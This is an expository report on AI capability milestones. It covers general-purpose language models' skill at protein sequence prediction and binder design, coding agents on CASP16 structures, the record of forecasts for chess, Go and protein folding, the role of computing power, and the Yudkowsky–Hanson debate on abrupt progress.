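In November Xinming Tu, a researcher at Phylo, tested what language models know about protein sequences when they have no tools. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (2026), Tu gave each model the beginning of a protein and asked for the amino acids that come next. A model might have memorised a famous protein from scientific papers, so Tu chose 668 proteins from single-celled organisms (bacteria and archaea). They belong to 167 families of unknown function, none of which had a measured structure or more than three papers about it.

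As a control, Tu also shuffled each protein's amino acids and asked the same question again. Shuffling keeps the proportions of amino acids the same, so a model that relies only on which ones are common would do equally well on both versions. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones.

| Model | Type | Real minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
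|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General-purpose | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein language model | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein language model | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General-purpose | 7.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | General-purpose | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose | 0.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General-purpose | 0.9 |

A general-purpose model beat protein language models, which is remarkable because those models learn only from protein sequences. The ranking depends on the test, however. ESM-2 was trained to fill in gaps using the amino acids on both sides, and it scored 34.6 when it saw both sides but only 7.0 when it saw just the beginning of a protein.

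Tu infers that Anthropic trained its recent models on large numbers of protein sequences. His best evidence is that Claude did better on larger protein families, as protein language models do, even when nobody had written a paper about the family. Training on a sequence database, unlike training on scientific prose, would produce this pattern because a database holds more examples from larger families. The ability also first appeared in Opus 4.7 and grew in later versions, while models from other companies stayed near zero. Better reasoning is an unlikely explanation, because those other models' general reasoning had also improved over the same period. Tu based his inference on the models' answers, without Anthropic's training records, but it is convincing.

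Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen added 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the Claude models' training data ended, and that shared less than half of their sequence with any earlier protein. The latest Claude models could still predict these proteins, so they were not simply reciting sequences they had memorised.

This control matters because the main test allowed relatives that were almost 90% identical, and a model that had memorized such a relative could copy most of the answers from it. For the August proteins, copying the nearest relative would give fewer than half of the answers. That would still be well above the score on a shuffled protein, so the control rules out memorization of the exact protein but not help from distant relatives. Protein language models get the same help, since they learn the regularities of protein families.

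Claude therefore has a protein language model's skill alongside its other abilities, but it probably gained that skill from protein data, as a specialised model does. The result is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning learned in other fields carries over to proteins. The skill also can't explain much of the August result, because Opus 4.8 was poor at predicting sequences and SolubleMPNN had generated most of them.

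### Designs from GPT-6.2

OpenAI made a broader claim in a preprint of 24 November, *GPT-6 as a Universal Foundation Model for Protein Biology*. It said its models had an "intrinsic" ability to design proteins, meaning they used only reasoning and general programming tools. In the best-known experiment, the models worked this way for only one of the steps.

GPT-6.2 received the structures of five targets and wrote code to generate shapes for small binders. SolubleMPNN then supplied the sequences, and other specialised models helped select candidates. OpenAI's research partner, Onava, tested 322 candidates, of which 35 (10.9%) bound. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) lists 18 successful binders for IL-17A but only one for TrkA.

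Four of the five targets also appeared in Anthropic's study, but the 10.9% and Anthropic's 27% are not comparable because teams filter candidates and define binding differently. If 100 of 1,000 designs would bind, a laboratory that tests all of them will report a success rate of 10%, while one that tests only the 100 most promising of them and finds 40 binders will report 40%. OpenAI makes a similar point about RFdiffusion, a specialised design model whose original study reported higher rates. A fair comparison would put shapes from both models through the same filters and laboratory tests. On computational measures, GPT-6.2's designs scored slightly below RFdiffusion's.

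In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 received the shapes of existing binders with their sequences hidden and had to propose new sequences itself. This makes the result better evidence of the model's own ability.

| Binder shapes | Sequences tested | Bound | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, for MDM2 | 88 | 75 | 85% |
| Known, for VEGF-A | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| Known, for PD-1 | 59 | 8 | 14% |
| Three unpublished shapes | 107 | 14 | 13% |

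GPT-6.2 may have seen the original sequences of the known binders in training. It succeeded on 58% of the known shapes overall and 13% of the unpublished ones, as one would expect if memory had helped. But it did no better on the known shapes for PD-1 than on the unpublished shapes, so the unpublished ones may simply have been difficult.

Memory of the exact answer cannot explain the 14 successes on unpublished shapes. For one of these shapes, GPT-6.2 wrote two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. Across the experiment, 38 of the 123 binders shared only 30 to 50% of their sequence with the original, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026). Of the four results, this is the best evidence that a general-purpose model can write a working sequence without copying it or having a specialised model write it. Specialised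 models may still have helped to choose which sequences to test.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound their target. This rate is not comparable to the 10.9% because modifying an antibody that already works is much easier than designing a binder from scratch.

The preprint also reports mixed results from computational tests. An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded on 43.7% of designs that had to hold a given structural feature in place, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. In designing proteins with a specified overall shape, it scored 18.9%, about level with the specialised model Proteina at 17.1%. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* reports that GPT-6.2 placed small molecules on proteins correctly about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialised model DiffDock-L. That score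 would mean much less if many of the test molecules were in GPT-6.2's training data, because the model could have recalled known complexes.

OpenAI's models were far worse than the specialised model ESMFold2 at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. The mean TM-score was 0.16 for GPT-5.6, 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for the unreleased model, compared with 0.93 for ESMFold2. GPT-5.6 did no better than chance, and even the unreleased model's average was below 0.5, the threshold that usually indicates the right fold.

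The unreleased model could have averaged 0.38 by getting most proteins slightly right, or by scoring 0.9 on 29% of them and doing no better than chance on the rest. The second pattern would raise the suspicion that the model had memorized the high-scoring proteins or close relatives of them.

These models may do better at design than at prediction because design allows more freedom. Many shapes can bind the same target, so a model can produce a simple one, and researchers can discard poor designs before testing. In a prediction test, the model has to find the particular shape that a natural protein takes.

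In Nature's report on the preprint, some researchers doubted how well the models understand proteins. OpenAI has not disclosed the biological data it used in training, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the models are relying on memorised data. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, called the work a proof of principle and said that key steps still need specialised systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. Tu's test resolves part of the doubt, because he found no sign that OpenAI had trained GPT-6.2 on sequences at scale. This makes the model's success with unpublished shapes more impressive, but his test would not detect training on protein structures.

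### Coding agents on CASP16 proteins

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., December 2026) tested how well general-purpose models could predict protein structures with ordinary software but no specialised neural network. It tested 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each a general-purpose model with a harness that lets it write and run programs. The agents had a fixed time to predict the position of every atom in proteins from CASP16, the 2024 contest. They could search databases of sequences and measured structures in the open-book test but not in the closed-book test.

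Claude Fable 5.2 did best. Its mean GDT_TS was 56.9 with the databases, which indicates the right broad shape, and 24.1 without them, which is little better than chance.

With access to the databases, the agents scored nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close template among the measured structures. When a search found no template, their average score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's. Modellers were building on templates successfully long before deep learning, so the agents' good scores mostly reflect skill at finding and adapting existing data. For proteins without a template, the agents could still search for related sequences, the evolutionary evidence that AlphaFold 2 used so well, but they evidently gained much less from it.

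The agents also had trouble identifying their better attempts. Traditional programs that estimate a structure's energy were only slightly better than chance at choosing the better of two attempts by the same agent. The leading groups at CASP16 had similar trouble, even with specialised models.

CASP16 ran from May to August 2024, and its answers were no longer secret by December 2026. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* described many of the structures in 2025, and a preprint by the assessors discussed the single proteins in May of that year. Developers of late-2026 models had probably collected at least some of this material for training.

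The closed-book score suggests that Fable 5.2 remembered few of the answers. If it had memorised half of the structures perfectly and scored 20 on the rest, its average would have been 60 instead of 24.1.

A leak through the databases would be more serious, because an agent could download the correct structure. Some targets had no match in the template search, so at least their own structures were probably missing from the database. AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024 and cannot have learned from structures published later, so any leak would have favoured the agents. The agents' poor results on proteins without templates are therefore more convincing than their near-equality with AlphaFold 3 on the others, which a leak could have inflated.

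A cleaner test would use structures that became public only after a model's training data ended, as Tu did with sequences. *Calpha* (2026) describes a test in which GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek must write out protein structures without tools. The test adds 200 structures to the CASP16 set, but the public archive released them in January and February 2025, so a model trained in 2026 may have seen them.

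Zheng and colleagues conclude that people had "totally underestimated" coding agents at protein folding. The closed-book results do not support this, but the open-book results give it some support, because few people would have expected a general-purpose model to rival AlphaFold 3 on any large group of proteins without running a similar network.

### One model or many?

OpenAI's preprint proposes a universal model for protein biology. Horsman doubts that one model will replace the specialised ones, because biology is so varied and specialised tools, often built on private data, keep doing better. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, also expects specialised models to stay ahead on most individual tasks, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*. Specialised models are clearly ahead on whole structures for now.

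OpenAI's TM-scores rose from 0.16 to 0.38 over a few models, and Tu's results show that a general-purpose model can overtake specialised ones at their own task. But if Tu is right about the training data, Anthropic achieved this by adding the specialised models' data to a general-purpose model's training. Another company could presumably do the same, and could add structures as well. Rapid improvement on proteins would then depend heavily on what developers chose to train on, and would be weak evidence of progress in fields that have no comparable archive.

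A biologist who wants a binder has little reason to care whether Claude or SolubleMPNN wrote the sequence, but the difference matters for judging what else Claude could do. Knowledge of bacterial protein families is of little use outside biology. Claude's ability to run a two-day project is more likely to carry over, since about two thirds of Anthropic's prompt concerned general matters such as dividing up work, checking results and staying within a budget. However, Claude still needed those instructions, which Anthropic had revised over several trial runs, as well as good specialised programs, and many fields have neither.

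## How well these milestones were forecast

People who forecast these milestones made large errors in both directions. The table compares some of the best-documented forecasts with what happened. Several come from users of Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from thousands of people, and three of the Go forecasts come from Brundage.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
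| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| David Levy | 1968 | No chess program will beat him within 10 years | He beat the leading program in 1978 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Programs will overtake people at Go in 4 years | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | Go will take about 10 more years | The same match, 8 years early |
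| Michael Bowling | 2015 | Go will take 5 years at most | The same match, a year later |
| Metaculus users | Early 2016 | 64% chance that AlphaGo beats Lee | AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| Mohammed AlQuraishi | 2018 | Protein scores above 90 for most targets in about 10 years | AlphaFold 2 did it in 2020 |
| Metaculus users | From early 2019 | Over 80% chance of a protein breakthrough by 2031 | AlphaFold 2 came very close to the required score in 2020 |

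Simon and Newell based their chess forecast on recent programs and the pace of research, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts. They were 30 years too early, but Simon never took the forecast back. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called the pair's predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

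Levy, a strong chess player, did better by betting against the researchers. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he saw no point in playing a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough. He won the bet by beating the program CHESS 4.7.

In Go, expert knowledge did not guarantee a good forecast. Coulom, who had introduced the search method that strong Go programs used, was off by eight years. Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, forecast correctly. Yamashita extrapolated from past gains in Go programs' strength and was off by one year. Even after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, some experts thought Lee might still win, according to Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*.

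### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 64% is neither right nor wrong by itself. The usual way to score it is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. AlphaGo won, so the 64% forecast scored (0.64 − 1)², or 0.13. If Lee had won, it would have scored 0.41. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

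The same crowd did worse during the match. After AlphaGo won the first two games, Metaculus users gave Lee a 25% chance of winning at least one of the other three (*Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*). He won the fourth, so that forecast's Brier score was 0.56. The original 64% forecast that AlphaGo would win the match implied that Lee had about a 42% chance in each game, and so an 81% chance of winning at least one of three. Two losses were a good reason to lower that figure, but the crowd may have lowered it too far.

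Neither one score nor a handful of famous cases can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If someone gives ten milestones a 70% chance each, seven of them happening is weak evidence of good calibration. A forecaster whose "70%" events happen only half the time would still see at least seven of ten happen in 17% of such sets.

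Metaculus examined its users' forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and found an average Brier score of 0.207. It argues that this is much better than chance, though it has an interest in its forecasts looking accurate. In its own simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 on those questions nearly a quarter of the time, so 64 questions are too few to tell good calibration from moderately bad calibration.

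Forecasts with a respectable average score can still be biased. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The crowd's score was 0.203, almost exactly what a calibrated crowd would expect. But the typical forecast implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and only 11 did. A calibrated crowd would see a total that low about 2.5% of the time if the events were independent, and more often if they were linked. Over these short periods (half of the questions ran for 77 days or less), users probably expected AI to move faster than it did.

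### The 2016 expert survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) collected the largest early set of milestone forecasts in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. They ran the survey in May and June 2016, just after AlphaGo beat Lee, so they asked a harder question about Go, which was when a program could beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played.

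Each researcher saw four milestones chosen at random from a list of 32, so between 24 and 52 people answered each question. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The median is the date when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best humans | 2019 | Not met by February 2023 |
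| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | Met in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Possibly met in 2020 |
| Beat the best Go players with human-sized training | Early 2034 | Not met by February 2023 |

Most of the outcomes here come from Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, which checked all 32 of the survey's milestones in February 2023. The poker forecast was very good. The Angry Birds forecast was the most confident of the five, with one group of researchers putting the chance of success within six years at 90%, but it failed.

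AlphaGo's successors remain far from meeting the Go milestone. The survey question cited *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2015), which estimated that Lee had probably played 50,000 games in his life. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games, nearly 100 times as many.

The 2034 date for Go also combines two sets of answers that hardly overlap. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports them separately. Half of the researchers were asked when the milestone would reach a given probability, and their median answers were 50% within 8.5 years and 90% within 19.5. The other half were asked how likely it was within a fixed number of years, and their median answer for 20 years was only 25%. The two questions are logically equivalent, so the researchers did not have a settled view of when the milestone would be reached.

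Rethink Priorities judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened; the researchers had expected about 9. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to happen 1.5 times as fast (0.29), so they were about right on the overall pace. By 2023 AI had done better than they expected at writing and programming, and worse at games and robotics.

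The score is less impressive given how few milestones had happened. A person who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.215. Nobody knew that share in 2016, and Rethink Priorities' method of rounding forecasts down made the researchers look somewhat worse than they were. Still, the score is only weak evidence that they could tell which milestones would come first. It also depends on a few close judgments about whether a milestone had been met. Rethink Priorities first calculated 0.19, then changed its verdict on StarCraft and one other milestone, which cut the researchers' lead over a coin toss by a third.

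### Why the wording matters

DeepMind's AlphaStar did not meet the full StarCraft milestone, which was to beat the best players at least half the time "given a video of the screen". It outranked almost everyone on the public server but not the very best players, and it received data about the units instead of video images. Metaculus had asked a looser question, about beating a professional, and counted AlphaStar's first wins in January 2019. Before those matches, Metaculus users had expected such a win to take about 18 more months, according to Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*

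The Atari milestone is harder to judge. In 2020 DeepMind announced that Agent57 had beaten a human baseline on all 57 games in a standard set. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, checked this result against the milestone's wording. The human testers had practised each game for only about two hours, and players online had posted higher scores for some games. "All Atari games" could mean hundreds of games, but researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a larger list, so a program that could play those could probably learn the rest. Grace concluded that the milestone had more likely than not become feasible, about five years before the median forecast date. Rethink Priorities still counted it as unmet in 2023.

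They could disagree partly because the survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Success shows that a task was feasible, but if nobody has succeeded, the task may be too hard or laboratories may have lost interest, as DeepMind largely did with StarCraft after 2019. The unmet game milestones are therefore weaker evidence of slow progress than they appear.

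Limits on training can matter as much as the score. *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult exploration game, is one of the 57 games that Agent57 beat. A Metaculus question required a program to master the game within 50 million frames of play, and that question was still open in 2022. The best program at the time had used 1.2 billion frames, 24 times the limit.

Whether the protein and chess forecasts were correct also depends on small differences in wording. Metaculus set its threshold for a protein breakthrough at a GDT score of 90 and gives AlphaFold 2's result as 87, apparently the figure for the hardest proteins. AlphaFold 2's median score for all targets was above the threshold. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion "unless the rules bar it from competition". Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 but never held the title, so read literally, their prediction had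 not come true even then.

### Surprises and hints

AlphaGo's win is remembered as a surprise to experts, and accounts of it usually cite Coulom's ten-year forecast. Bowling's correct forecast gets much less attention. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go from before the win, and he thought that claims that experts had agreed it would take another decade relied on cherry-picked examples.

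Forecasts can also look better than they were when news of the result has begun to leak. Metaculus opened the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) on 22 December 2015. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui in private two months earlier, and Demis Hassabis had hinted at a breakthrough, but the crowd's forecast was only around 30% until DeepMind announced the result, when it jumped to 90%. The 90% forecast has a Brier score of 0.01, and the 30% forecast has a score of 0.49.

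Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows a final forecast of 98% from 571 people. The question closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo led 2–0 and needed to win only one of the three remaining games. Even a player only as strong as Lee would have had an 87.5% chance of doing so.

Metaculus lists protein folding as a milestone that did not surprise its users, but they began forecasting after the first AlphaFold had won the 2018 contest. The question's deadline was also 2031, so their confidence does not show that they expected success in 2020.

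Questions about when an event will happen distort the record in another way. Events that come early are settled first, while late ones are still pending, which can make progress look faster than it is. When Dillon looked at 41 such questions, seven had been settled, six of them earlier than the crowd expected. To correct for this bias, Dillon checked the five events that the crowd had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then, and found that only two had.

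### Recent benchmarks

Experts' recent forecasts for some benchmarks have been too low. In a late 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. An earlier study by the institute found that both specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events, had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

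However, the programming result rests on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a comment on the institute's post. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve at least five about 16% of the time. Earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total.

Other forecasters did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in a survey about 2025 was basically right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Experts' recent caution is therefore not shared by every group or found on every measure. Nor does it show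 how far to trust much longer-range forecasts, such as the AGI timelines the institute asked its panel for in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### Trends and intuition

In this small record, people who extended a measured trend usually forecast better than people who relied on intuition. Specialists had several years' warning of Kasparov's defeat from chess ratings. In spring 2016 Brundage extended the trend in Atari scores and predicted that the median score across games would reach 190 to 250% of the human level by the end of the year. Two later results from DeepMind were near the bottom and top of that range. Epoch AI thinks forecasters were wrong about Cybench partly because they stressed how hard the tasks looked and did not extend the existing trend.

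Brundage also projected AlphaGo's rating for the Lee match from DeepMind's tests of the program on different amounts of hardware. Allowing for the longer thinking time, he got a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level. DeepMind later rated the version that beat Lee at 3,739. But DeepMind had improved the program in the meantime, so comparing the two ratings doesn't test the hardware trend alone.

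Extrapolation fails when the trend changes, and Yamashita was lucky in his timing. Zen, one of the best Go programs, gained only about 58 Elo points a year between 2011 and DeepMind's tournament. At that rate it would have needed another 28 years to reach 3,500. Someone who repeated Yamashita's extrapolation in 2015 could have predicted a much later date than Coulom did. Brundage doubted that an extrapolation would have given ten years or more, especially given the progress just before AlphaGo's win. But even the experimental Zen19X would have needed more than ten years at the average pace since 2011.

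Protein prediction had the same difficulty, since nobody could be sure in 2018 which past results to extrapolate from. Extending a line through the scores from the two contests before CASP14 would have predicted AlphaFold 2's score on the hardest proteins to within about five points, but extrapolating from the decade before 2012, when scores were flat, would have suggested almost no progress.

In both fields, a well-funded laboratory joined a contest among small teams, which could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small teams' results. However, Brundage reports that specialists in game AI at a gathering around 2015 agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. He recommends separate forecasts for different levels of effort, data and hardware. Coulom's forecast of ten years might have been reasonable for a team of two with a few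 dozen processors.

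## What the cases share, and whether they point to abrupt progress

The first table compares how developers achieved the main results and how testers measured them. Jumps are in years of earlier progress.

| Case | Measure | Jump above the trend | Resources | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ | Just under 2 years | 480 custom chips | Six games; Kasparov could not study the upgraded machine |
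| AlphaGo, 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 1 to 17 years | 15–20 staff; 48 TPUs during play | Five games |
| AlphaStar, 2018 | Beat two professionals 10–0 | No usable trend | About 400,000 TPU-hours for the 2019 version | One map, one race, no camera |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Beat the world champions 2–0 | No usable trend | About 7 × 10^22 calculations | 17 of 117 heroes |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Median GDT_TS of 92.4 | 0.5 to 8 years | About 34,000 TPU core-hours for one training run | Unpublished structures, outside assessors |
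| Claude's protein binders, 2026 | 27% of designs bound | No usable trend | Up to 12,500 H100-hours per run | Outside laboratories; expert-written prompt |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | No usable trend; best score was 0.5% six months earlier | $26,098 for the test; training cost unknown | Private games, minimal harness |

The second covers how general each system was and what happened next.

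| Case | Generality | What other tests changed | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess only | Programs on ordinary computers passed the best humans by 2006 | Little outside chess |
| AlphaGo | Go only, but the method later worked for chess and shogi | An attacker beat KataGo, a similar program, almost every time | New ideas for Go players |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II only | Under tighter limits it beat most players but not the very best | Little outside the game |
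| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 only | 29 of 3,193 public teams beat it | Little outside the game |
| AlphaFold 2 | Single proteins | Result held up; antibodies and RNA proved much harder | Standard tool in biology; effect on medicine unclear |
| Claude's protein binders | General-purpose model running specialised ones | Without such tools, agents did poorly on unfamiliar proteins | May let newcomers design binders |
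| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | A harness with better memory raised the score to 99.9% | None from the games themselves |

Only AlphaGo passes the ten-year mark that AI Impacts uses for a substantial jump, and only on some comparisons. AlphaFold 2 comes close. The size of these jumps was a poor guide to their usefulness, because only AlphaFold 2 has had a large practical effect so far. A predicted protein structure is useful in itself, whereas a winning move matters only to people who play the game.

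AlphaFold 2's result also held up best, probably because its developers had no control over the test. In StarCraft and Go, new conditions exposed weaknesses that had not shown in the famous matches. Astra's score later rose, so a first test can also understate a system's ability.

In chess, Go and protein prediction, a company also entered the field with more money or a better-organised team than its academic rivals. It is unclear how much of the progress came from these advantages.

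### How much came from computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, conclude that computing power accounts for about half or more of the improvement in each of chess, Go, protein prediction, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

For each field they collected the performance of past systems and the compute those systems used, then fitted a straight line:

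performance = a + b × log10(compute)

The slope b is the gain that goes with ten times as much compute.

| Field | Data points | Gain with ten times the compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Protein structures | 5 | 6.7 GDT_TS points | 87% |
| Weather forecasts | 18–22 | Error falls by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
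| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | Success rate of wells rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

The last column is a statistic called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

It is 100% if every system lies exactly on the line and 0% if the line predicts no better than the average does.

The protein figure is very weak. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from CASP and found usable compute figures for only five systems. One of the five, for the first AlphaFold, is a guess based on a similar program. The line also can't continue for long, because from a score of 92 it would pass the maximum of 100 after about a sixteenfold increase in compute.

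A bigger problem is that compute and algorithms improved over the same years in all five fields, so fitting a line to compute alone attributes the gains from both to compute. Suppose that every five years compute grows tenfold and adds 100 Elo points, while better algorithms add another 150. The fitted line will show a gain of 250 points per tenfold increase in compute and an R² of 100%, although compute caused only 40% of the improvement.

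Thompson and colleagues reply that people in these fields have tested the effect of compute directly. Weather forecasters, for example, can run a model for twice as long and see whether the forecast improves. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers, which they would be unlikely to do if it brought no benefit. Both points show that compute helps, but not how much of the slope is due to it. In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

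Experiments that keep the program fixed are more informative, and they suggest that compute plays a large role. DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on 2 to 280 GPUs imply a gain of about 200 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. The Deep Blue team used the same figure when planning its hardware. This figure is not far below the slopes in the table.

But experiments that keep the hardware fixed also show large gains from algorithms. Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer, three years before Deep Blue did it on a supercomputer. Programmers developed the modern program using much faster machines, so this test doesn't fully isolate the algorithm.

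These findings are compatible because compute and algorithms multiply each other's value, as AlphaGo's GPUs and neural networks did. Similarly, doubling both the length and width of a rectangle quadruples its area, and no one can say what percentage of the increase is due to its length.

The choice of compute measure also matters. For chess, Thompson and colleagues used positions searched per second. This would badly understate AlphaZero's compute, because AlphaZero searched a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but did far more calculation on each one.

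The trend lines are also too imprecise to rule out jumps of a few years. Programs' ratings typically differed from them by about 180 Elo points in chess and 400 in Go. Ratings in the same data rose by an average of 38 points a year in chess and 84 in Go, so each of these errors equals nearly five years of progress.

### Crossing the human range

Another measure of abruptness is how long programs took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human. In chess this took about 49 years by AI Impacts' count, which starts in 1957 with Alex Bernstein's program, the first that could play a complete game, and ends in 2006. The starting point is uncertain because the program's rating of about 800 comes from a chart whose sources AI Impacts could not find.

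Go took more than 30 years. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs passed human beginners some time before 1987. She ends the count in 2017 because of both AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in May and the newer version that DeepMind announced in October. The October version beat the May version in 89 of 100 games, so it was probably stronger than Ke if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against him.

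These long crossings of the human range count against an argument that Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made about intelligence in general. He thought the gap between an average person and Einstein was tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, so AI might pass through the human range almost at once. In chess, at least, the human range is very wide. Beginners play so badly that the first complete program was about as good as they were.

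Programs can still cross the last part of the range quickly. Chess programs had to gain about 2,080 points between 1957 and 2006, from 800 to Carlsen's later record of 2,882, or about 42 points a year. AI Impacts quotes a figure of 2,200 for professional level, and at the average pace the remaining third of the range would take 16 years.

AlphaGo went from its first win over a professional to its win over Ke in 19 months. One reason for this speed is that, as Grace notes, the top ranks seem closer together than the lower ones. But progress also became much faster. The version that beat Lee was rated 595 points above the one that had beaten Fan Hui five months earlier, a gain that would have taken seven years at 84 points a year.

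Developers have good reason to speed up when they are close to beating the best humans. A company that might beat the world champion next year will find money and staff more easily than one that might do it in twenty years. IBM upgraded Deep Blue and played Kasparov again 15 months after losing to him. In other fields, too, AI could take decades to reach professional level and then pass the best professionals within a year or two.

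### The dispute over abrupt progress

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have argued since 2008 about whether a single AI project could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world, an event they call "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that AlphaGo Zero is evidence for his side, which holds that this could happen.

Yudkowsky gives three reasons for seeing AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI progress could be abrupt. First, it discarded centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go and played better without it, so such knowledge may do little to prevent rapid progress in other fields. Second, one laboratory built it with a fairly simple design, whereas he understood Hanson to expect that AI would need many specialised parts from many companies. Third, in about two years, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional on equal terms to being far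 better than any human. They did this without improving their own code, although Yudkowsky had expected self-improvement to be the main cause of sudden gains.

Yudkowsky concedes that AlphaGo is not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that suits self-play. He also admits that he would have lost money betting against AlphaGo, because progress was faster than even he expected.

Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, powerful tool in a long series. Computers have had superhuman ways to sort lists for decades, and such tools have not added up to general intelligence. In his experience, most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and the details matter more than any single tool. An AI that could do most jobs would need a range of skills more like a nation's than a firm's. A single invention can transform one firm's product, but nations share inventions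 and grow much more steadily than firms do. Hanson asked those who disagreed to collect data on many software projects and show that breakthroughs in AI are larger and more general than those in other software.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very fast change eventually, but with clear steps on the way. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says he predicts that world output will double within four years before it ever doubles within one. He argues that if people can build something impressive now, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a year earlier, and that companies would have had good reason to do so because that version would already have been valuable. He therefore expects smooth progress wherever people are already investing a lot of effort and money, and thinks Yudkowsky overrates the size of AlphaGo's jump.

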